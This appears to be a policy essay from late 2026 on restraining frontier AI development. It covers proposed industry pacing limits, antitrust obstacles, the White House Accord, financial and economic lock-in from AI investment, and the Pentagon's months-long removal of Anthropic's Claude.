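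OpenAI later proposed its own common limit. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit not to pass certain thresholds until they could monitor their models better (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity would make a poor limit by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions. Pachocki did not name an initial threshold or a date.

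Eight days later, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. If six more generations separate today's models from dangerous ones, as he supposes, Anthropic's waits would total only 12 weeks. On the same assumption, the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. That is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk, but only if every company has to wait.

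Even that law would fall far short of a halt, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely.

### What the companies might gain

A shared slowdown would help whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that costly regulation would crush new competitors.

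Amodei asks for some things that an industry seeking protection would normally try to avoid. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Both would expose Anthropic to costs. OpenAI, too, says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

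A company can favour a slowdown out of sincere concern about the risks or out of commercial interest, and for now both seem to be reasons for the same policy. If the leader changes, the two motives will be easier to tell apart, because a company that wants a slowdown mainly to protect its lead will lose interest in one when it falls behind.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to cut output without considering whether it had benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in its briefing *AI Pacing Agreements* that a plaintiff could describe a joint slowdown as such an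 agreement. A statute on joint research gives companies only partial protection.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low prices would lead to dangerous structures. The Court left it to Congress to decide when competition is too risky.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September. They say the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Much of their evidence for an agreement comes from the public replies to Amodei's essay, and it looks thin because nobody who replied named a limit or a date. A signed commitment to Pachocki's thresholds would give them a much stronger case.

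AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. In the only official response so far, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," an attempt to keep out competitors (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Companies can still lobby together for a law that binds them all, because the courts protect joint appeals to government. The safest legal route to a common limit is therefore legislation, which would have to go through Congress and a president who opposes such a limit.

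### The White House Accord beside binding rules

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding," but it creates no new legal requirement (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The table compares the accord with the law Amodei proposed in November and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

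| | White House Accord | Amodei's proposed law | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Companies monitor their models | Risk assessment at the start, and a wait before a new model improves the next | Prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who audits | Company staff and an independent auditor | Government or auditors it approves, and evaluators inside the company | Inspectors under the treaty |
| Who sets standards | The companies, at regular meetings | Law and regulators | The treaty and its technical body |
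| After a breach | Staff and a committee of the board see that the company fixes the problem | Officials can stop training, internal use or release | Domestic penalties, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

The accord does not limit how fast or far a company may develop its models. There is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that ignored its auditor would mainly harm its own reputation. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception, but it would struggle to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust."

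Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access, and sometimes for money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access an employee would have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset its client.

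### Whether voluntary steps replace law or prepare for it

Opponents of regulation can cite the accord as proof that the companies are already dealing with the problem, and legislators who would rather not vote on AI can now use it as a credible reason not to. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes the accord as an attempt to avoid heavy regulation, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves."

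The accord leaves room for legislation, since its signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as a first version of the law he wants. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A few days later Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). The flaws that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI show that even limited access can produce evidence useful to a regulator.

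Evidence from other industries suggests that voluntary rules work best when a regulator backs them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. They found no sign that members reduced pollution faster than other companies, and some evidence that members reduced it more slowly. The programme had no outside audits or explicit penalties at the time.

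After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the institute much of the credit for safer plants but stresses that it could turn to the federal regulator when an operator refused to cooperate. AI companies now have something like the institute's inspectors, but no regulator that can shut down a training run.

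## How commercial dependence raises the cost of restraint

As companies build data centres and customers rearrange their work around AI, a restraint regime becomes harder to adopt. This is a form of lock-in, in which past investment and habit make giving up a technology much harder than never adopting it would have been. Barnett considers society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, though he thinks governments could still undo the influence of AI companies. But society can depend either on existing AI, which the draft treaty would let people keep using, or on AI continuing to improve, which the treaty would end.

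### Where lock-in comes from

The political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains how lock-in works in politics, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, who had asked how an inferior technology can keep its lead over a better one. Arthur's answer was increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step more attractive relative to switching. A company that has built an expensive factory can't get its money back, so it keeps the factory open as long as sales cover the running costs. People also get better at using the technology they already have. Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, and investors put money into whichever one they expect to win, which helps it win.

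Pierson thought politics was even more prone to lock-in than markets. Groups that gain from a policy can use their gains to change the rules in their favour, and politicians who face an election soon care little about consequences twenty years away. Gregory Unruh applied similar reasoning to fossil fuels in *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000). Cars needed roads, so governments built them and taxed fuel to pay for more. Carmakers, road builders and officials all had reason to keep the system going, and a cleaner alternative to the car had to compete with the whole system.

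AI equipment has a shorter life than fossil fuel equipment. A coal power station can run for forty years, while companies usually write off AI chips over five or six. If companies stopped investing now, most of today's chips would have little value left by the early 2030s, though the buildings and power lines would last longer. AI lock-in would therefore weaken fairly quickly without new investment, but companies are currently investing on an enormous scale.

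### Reliance on AI that already exists

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22 per cent of American firms were using AI by the summer of 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from around 1,500 in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

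These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much they would miss it. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails could go back to writing them. People become more dependent when they lose the skill to do the work themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues report that 19 experienced doctors in Poland found growths in 28 per cent of patients before they started using AI to spot them during colonoscopies, and in 22 per cent when they worked without it afterwards. The study was observational, and the patients or the workload may also have changed, but a loss of skill is a plausible explanation.

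If training were halted, the doctors could keep using this tool and ChatGPT's users could keep using ChatGPT. Existing models would slowly go out of date, but the draft treaty allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on each one, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That is probably enough to teach a model about recent events and fix security flaws. Reliance on existing AI becomes a serious obstacle only if governments have to restrict inference as well.

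The reaction to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows how strongly some users can feel about an existing model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the standard model for over a year. Users protested on Reddit and other social media. Some had built their work around the old model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within a week. The company also made GPT-5's tone warmer, and Altman said users would get plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again.

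On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users two weeks' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that complaints from the model's users had shaped the personality of its newer models. Users petitioned and protested again, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February. The percentage somewhat understates users' attachment, because only paying subscribers could choose the model by then. Even so, most users had moved on within six months, and OpenAI could ignore those who hadn't.

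These protesters wanted to keep an old model that a company had decided to replace with a newer one, so it would be wrong to count them as opponents of restraint. A regime that stopped new models but left existing ones alone would have suited them well. They might turn against restraint if a company told them that it threatened the model they loved, which would be untrue under the draft treaty but easy to believe.

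### Money that needs AI to keep improving

Unlike users, many investors have paid for models that don't exist yet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In January the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026. By July they planned to spend $720–745 billion, and in October $720–740 billion. Most of the money goes on chips and data centres.

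The companies used to pay for this comfortably out of their own income. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested, but in the same months of 2026 the difference was $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares. Together with Oracle, the four companies sold $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and Bank of America thinks spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow would cover (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*).

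Much of the financing is hard to see. The European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than $4 trillion of commitments that do not appear on the big technology companies' balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* adds that the debts often outlast the chips they paid for. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes real demand hard to gauge.

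Data centres can also run existing models, and demand for those is growing, so only part of this money depends on progress. Anthropic is an extreme case. In late October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, Mint reports. Its commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure came to about $895 billion, of which $70 billion was due within twelve months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The total equals about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it grows enormously, and it is hard to see how it could with its current models.

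| Figure, late 2026 | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users | Existing AI |
| 22% of US firms using AI | Existing AI |
| Anthropic's revenue, $81 billion a year | Existing AI |
| Four companies' capital spending, $720–740 billion | Both |
| Anthropic's computing commitments, $895 billion | Continued progress |
| Anthropic's value at its offer price, $1.4 trillion | Continued progress |

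The American economy has also come to depend on building AI. AI makes up about 3.6 per cent of the economy and will receive almost $1 trillion of investment this year, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Its share of growth is larger but disputed. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure probably overstates AI's contribution, because the United States imports much of the equipment, and imports do not add to its output.

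Spending adds to economic growth only when it rises. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so this year's increase is around $320 billion, equal to about 1 per cent of American output, although they spend some of it abroad. If they spent the same record sum again next year, their spending would add nothing to growth. If a halt sent them back to the 2025 level, the fall would subtract roughly what this year's increase added. A halt could therefore push the economy towards recession even if every existing model kept running.

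### What a halt would do to one data centre

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a cluster of AI chips and expects to earn $3 billion a year from it for five years, after running costs. Ignoring interest and inflation, its gain is

5 × $3 billion − $10 billion = $5 billion.

Now suppose that a halt on new models holds earnings at $1.5 billion a year. The result is

5 × $1.5 billion − $10 billion = −$2.5 billion.

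The halt makes the company $7.5 billion worse off than it expected. If it had foreseen this, it would not have built the cluster. Once the cluster exists, the company will keep running it, because it still brings in $1.5 billion a year. The company will also fight the halt, because lowering the chance of one by a percentage point is worth $75 million to it for this cluster alone.

If the halt came after two good years, the cluster would earn $10.5 billion in total and its owner would make a small profit. The owners of the newest clusters would therefore lose the most, and as long as spending nearly doubles each year, a large share of clusters at any time will be new.

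The halving of earnings is an assumption, and the actual drop could be smaller. If nobody may train a better model, existing models stay competitive for longer. AI companies would also save what they now spend developing the next one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing budget on research and training. Mint reports that Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, on revenue of about $17 billion, so even a modest cut in training would have made it profitable. Chipmakers and construction companies would have no such savings, and they would lose their future orders in a halt.

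Who bears the loss on the cluster depends on who paid for it. If the company borrowed $7 billion of the $10 billion, earnings of $7.5 billion repay the lenders and leave shareholders with only $500 million of their $3 billion. If it borrowed $9 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose $1.5 billion. As companies borrow more, more of the loss from a halt falls on the banks, insurers and pension funds that lend to them, and governments find it much harder to ignore those institutions' losses than shareholders' losses.

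These losers would have good reason to ask for compensation, but would probably have to get it from legislators. American courts seldom order the government to pay when a rule lowers the value of property without taking it. The Fifth Amendment payments that Scher and colleagues mention would cover chips the government seized, but probably not lower earnings on chips the owner kept. Some governments have paid anyway. When Germany decided in 2020 to stop burning coal, it promised €4.35 billion to two companies that mined and burned lignite, and up to €40 billion to the affected regions.

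Buying out the AI industry would cost more. If all the capital the four companies plan to spend in 2026 performed like the hypothetical cluster, covering the owners' losses would take about $180 billion. Replacing their expected profits as well would bring the total to about $550 billion. Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the banks in 2008, and many voters have resented it ever since.

### Savers and the stock market

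Two share sales in 2026 gave more of the public a stake in AI. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of its shares for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). On the day trading began, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe, and not to bend to business pressure, A News reports. His new shareholders therefore had notice that he might slow down, but if they sell their shares when he does, it will cost the company more to raise money.

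Most people own AI shares without having chosen them. The ten largest companies make up 39 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*). At the peak of the dot-com boom, the ten largest made up 29 per cent (Hindustan Times, *AI stock sell-off puts US retirement savings at risk*). Eight of today's ten are technology companies. Nearly two-thirds of people with a workplace retirement account at Fidelity, a large American fund manager, keep all of it in one ready-made fund, so many of them probably don't know how much of their savings depends on AI.

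A typical Irish pension fund holds 55 to 60 per cent of its money in shares, about 65 per cent of them American, according to The Irish Times' *Here’s why Irish pension holders should pay attention to the tech sell-off* (2026). If its American shares follow the index, the ten largest companies account for about 15 per cent of the whole fund. If a halt to AI development cut the value of those ten companies by a third, a saver would lose about 5 per cent of her pension directly, and more if other shares fell too. Someone about to retire with all her savings in American shares would lose 13 per cent. Such losses would annoy people, but savers often experience falls of this size.

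Britain's pensions regulator has started to treat restrictions on AI as a risk to pensions. In October it asked trustees to test how their funds would cope if companies adopted AI more slowly than expected, if the industry had overbuilt, or if governments tightened regulation, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. With such tests in place, a minister who proposed halting AI development could soon face an official estimate of what it would cost savers.

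Share prices may already react to the politics of AI. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the fall with voters' support for limits on data centres. However, investors were already nervous about technology companies' spending. The largest of these companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest quarterly reports (Finance.ua, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*). The election results may have added to a fall that was coming anyway.

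### Would a crash or job losses weaken the dependence?

Some people expect a collapse in AI shares to solve this problem for supporters of restraint, because investment would stop and a halt would then destroy less wealth. Such a collapse is plausible. Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price on their first day but had fallen slightly below it six days later. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, 87 per cent of 23 market contacts named AI as a risk to financial stability, more than named any other risk (Money Talks News' *AI Just Topped the Fed’s List of Financial Risks* (2026)).

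A crash could weaken lock-in through bankruptcy. Suppose the owner of the $10 billion cluster fails and a new owner buys it for $5 billion. The cluster would still earn $7.5 billion under a halt, so the new owner would make a $2.5 billion profit without any new models and would have much less reason to oppose the halt.

Governments may support the AI industry when its share prices fall. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that Washington increased its support as share prices fell in November. The Senate passed a bill that makes it easier to build data centres, and the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The timing is weak evidence that the fall prompted this support, because a major permitting bill takes more than a few days to write, and they also list an exemption for data-centre debt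 that regulators had signalled in the summer. Still, a president who ties his record to the stock market is unlikely to restrict the industry during a slump.

House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters tried to rule out AI bailouts in advance with a resolution they unveiled on 28 October (Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*) and introduced the next day with 11 colleagues. Casar (2026) calls on Congress to deny extra money and special regulatory relief to any AI company or lender that is close to collapse because of trouble in the AI market. Failing companies would go through bankruptcy, and public help would go to workers, retirees and poorer communities. One argument in the resolution is that AI-related companies produced as much as 75 per cent of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022.

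The resolution, H.Res. 1642, has no legal force and lapses when the outgoing Congress ends. But Waters is likely to chair the House Financial Services Committee from January, according to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026), and Senator Adam Schiff plans a similar resolution. The idea also has some appeal on the right. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) urges Republicans to adopt it, arguing that investors are more careful when they expect to bear their own losses.

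If investors believed the promise, they would lend less to AI companies now, which would reduce lock-in later. But they have reason to doubt it. On 29 September 2008 the US House voted down the bank rescue, share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed a revised version.

The resolution could also make restraint harder in one respect. Casar also sponsors the superintelligence ban, which could cause the kind of financial stress the resolution describes. Read literally, the resolution would deny owners the compensation that might persuade them to accept the ban. But it would allow help for retirees, and pension losses are the ones most voters would notice.

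Job losses would probably turn some voters against AI, as the polls suggest, but they would also deepen employers' dependence on it. A company that has replaced its customer service staff with AI depends on that existing AI, because it can't easily hire the staff back, particularly once they have found other work. The effect on governments could be more serious, because people who lose their jobs stop paying income tax.

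### States that live on AI revenue

Two works published in 2025 take this reasoning much further. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without any AI system rebelling. In their view, economies and states serve people partly because they need them. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so it can't ignore all of them for long. If AI does this work more cheaply, companies and governments will replace people a step at a time, and each step will look reasonable. Citizens could still vote, but their government would have much less to fear from them. Companies that profited would gain influence over politics and culture, and could use it to speed up the replacement.

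*The intelligence curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares states that live on AI with states that live on oil. A ruler who can live on oil money does not need a productive population, and so has less reason to pay for schools or tolerate opposition. Drago and Laine expect the same of states that live on AI. They want to make AI safe enough to spread widely, so that ordinary people own and control it, and to strengthen democratic institutions before the money arrives. Norway is the encouraging example, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine do not conclude that governments should halt AI development.

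The comparison rests on disputed evidence. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals generally did not make them more authoritarian.

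The United States is also far from dependent on AI revenue. In fiscal year 2024, individual income tax and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of federal revenue, while corporate income tax supplied about 11 per cent. California depends more on the industry because it collects a lot of income tax on share gains and on the shares that technology companies give their staff. Yet it has passed some of the strictest AI laws in the country, so a government can tax an industry heavily and still regulate it.

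The American government may gain a more direct financial interest in OpenAI. According to Townhall, Altman has offered it a 5 per cent stake in the company, and the administration considered the offer. If OpenAI is worth about $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, less than 1 per cent of annual federal spending. Although that would hardly matter to the budget, any official who proposed restraining OpenAI would be proposing to reduce the value of a government asset.

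Even a state dependent on AI revenue might accept a halt on new models if it could keep earning money from existing ones. Oil exporters often agree to limit production to keep prices up. But a state dependent on AI revenue could not easily give up inference, because its revenue would come from running the models. If governments delay restraint until the models in use are catastrophically dangerous, they would have to restrict the systems that fund their schools and pensions.

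## How military dependence makes withdrawal difficult

In 2026 the US military took about seven months to remove one company's AI model from its systems, even though the president had ordered the removal and competitors were eager to supply a replacement. The episode is the best evidence of how much armed forces have come to rely on AI.

### How Claude entered the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In early 2026 Claude was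 still the only AI model available on the military's classified systems (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*).

Much of Claude's work took place inside Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the company Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped to identify possible targets and write one-page reports for senior officers, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting. Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon, but the military used it in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the war with Iran that began on 28 February.

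### The dispute and its dates

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance laws did not anticipate what AI can do.

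On 24 February, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened either to label it a "supply chain risk," which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A government could try to use the same law against a company that held back a model for safety reasons.

Anthropic refused. Reports date the designation that followed to either 3 or 5 March because the government acted in stages:

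- On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth announced on social media that he was designating the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- On 4 March Anthropic received the letter.
- On 5 March the Pentagon made the decision public, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*.

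The designation therefore dates from 3 March. A memorandum of 5 March told the armed forces to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which put the deadline at the beginning of September. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the memorandum to 6 March.)

### The lawsuits and the new suppliers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a risk under two laws. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, from 2018, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority read this law to cover any supplier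 able to manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motive. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The lawsuits do little to explain why removal took so long. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and in April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation.

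The Pentagon found replacements almost immediately. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks within hours of Trump's order, and Google and xAI also signed contracts. OpenAI soon amended its agreement to add protections against domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon accepted some limits from a supplier it preferred.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October, about five weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said Claude had still been helping with intelligence and with operations against Iran the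 week before, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

They may have meant the last tenth of the work. Michael also had reason to say the move was going smoothly, and people who liked Claude had reason to say the opposite, so we can't be sure when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael's latest statement, on 20 November, was narrower than the October statement. He said only that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or the other purposes Anthropic refuses to allow (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

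### Why removal took months

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to a year and a half, but they measured different things.

| Time | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Scientific American | Swapping one model for another on a classified network |
| More than a month | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | The wait before the move away from Claude in Iran operations could start |
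| Six months | Trump and Hegseth | The deadline for removing Claude everywhere |
| 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, a military contractor | Certifying a new system that replaces an existing one |
| About seven months | The Pentagon's October statement | The actual removal, counted from 27 February |

Stanley's estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and Saunders's comes from a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The whole removal took less time than the low end of Saunders's range, probably because much of the work was putting new models into existing systems.

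Software that uses an AI model can quickly be switched to another, but on a classified network the replacement must first pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network takes "months and months and months."

Removing Claude also disrupted the tools people had built around it. Maven contained instructions and automated tasks that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers lost the agents they had made to search through large amounts of data. Air Force Times reports that some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for work that Claude had done, which they could still do, but more slowly.

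Users also needed retraining. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had worked with Claude for months knew which answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's.

Many users didn't want to stop using Claude. One contractor called it the best model and said that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. This preference may not have lasted. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he was not neutral.

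Some officials deliberately delayed because they expected a settlement. The head of information technology at one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, hoping for a deal before the deadline. That hope was reasonable. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Trump also met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

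Delay of this kind could be a particular problem for a pause. Officials who expect a rule to expire have a reason to keep their teams and plans ready, and perhaps to comply as little as they can. A prohibition with no end date gives them less reason to wait, unless they expect the next president to lift it.

Lockheed Martin, one of the largest weapons makers, expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single company's model. The Pentagon has since adopted the same approach, and Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, but it could also increase the military's overall dependence on AI by making it safer to build AI into more of its work.

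### Would it be harder to forgo newer models?

The Pentagon changed suppliers but kept the capability, because it replaced Claude with models of roughly the same kind. If it had been forced to give up language models altogether, users would have had nothing to switch to, and resistance would presumably have been much stronger. The draft treaty would not require that, however, because armed forces could keep the models they have.

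Forgoing newer models would be easier in practice than removing Claude, because nobody would have to recertify anything, rebuild software or learn a new model's mistakes. Models already in use would also keep working. The evidence before Judge Lin showed that a deployed model does not change on its own, and that its developer can't alter it or shut it down from outside. Armed forces would still have plenty to gain from existing models. One US official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with Claude, what took four hours on government systems, because the government's platform doesn't let him build agents or connect the model to his email, limitations the military could fix without a new model.

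States have accepted limits of this kind before. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there, so no military had to give them up.

The strategic objection is much harder to answer, because officers compare their equipment with what an enemy might have. Michael's main complaint about relying on a single model was that it might fall behind the frontier and put soldiers at a disadvantage. The appeals court made a similar assumption. Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with a model once the military had it, and the majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A halt would leave the Pentagon with such systems, though its rivals would be in the same position if they complied.

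Officials were willing to give up Claude when they had substitutes, but they were much less willing to go without Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities and no substitute. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Michael had said that Anthropic was a threat to the military's supply chain, but in May he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair weaknesses in software.

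War planners would therefore find it harder to forgo newer models than the people who use AI would. They would probably accept it only if they believed that rivals were doing the same.

The Pentagon's position in the dispute is less hostile to restraint than it looks. It said it objected to a company deciding what the military may do, and it asked for all *lawful* uses. A statute or treaty would change what is lawful. Military leaders could still lobby hard against one, but they could not object that a private company had imposed it.

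### American and Chinese plans

The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, assumes that models will keep improving. It calls for the military to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It also says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Its seven lead projects include work on swarms of autonomous weapons and on AI agents that help plan and carry out operations. The demand that AI contracts permit "any lawful use" comes from the same document.

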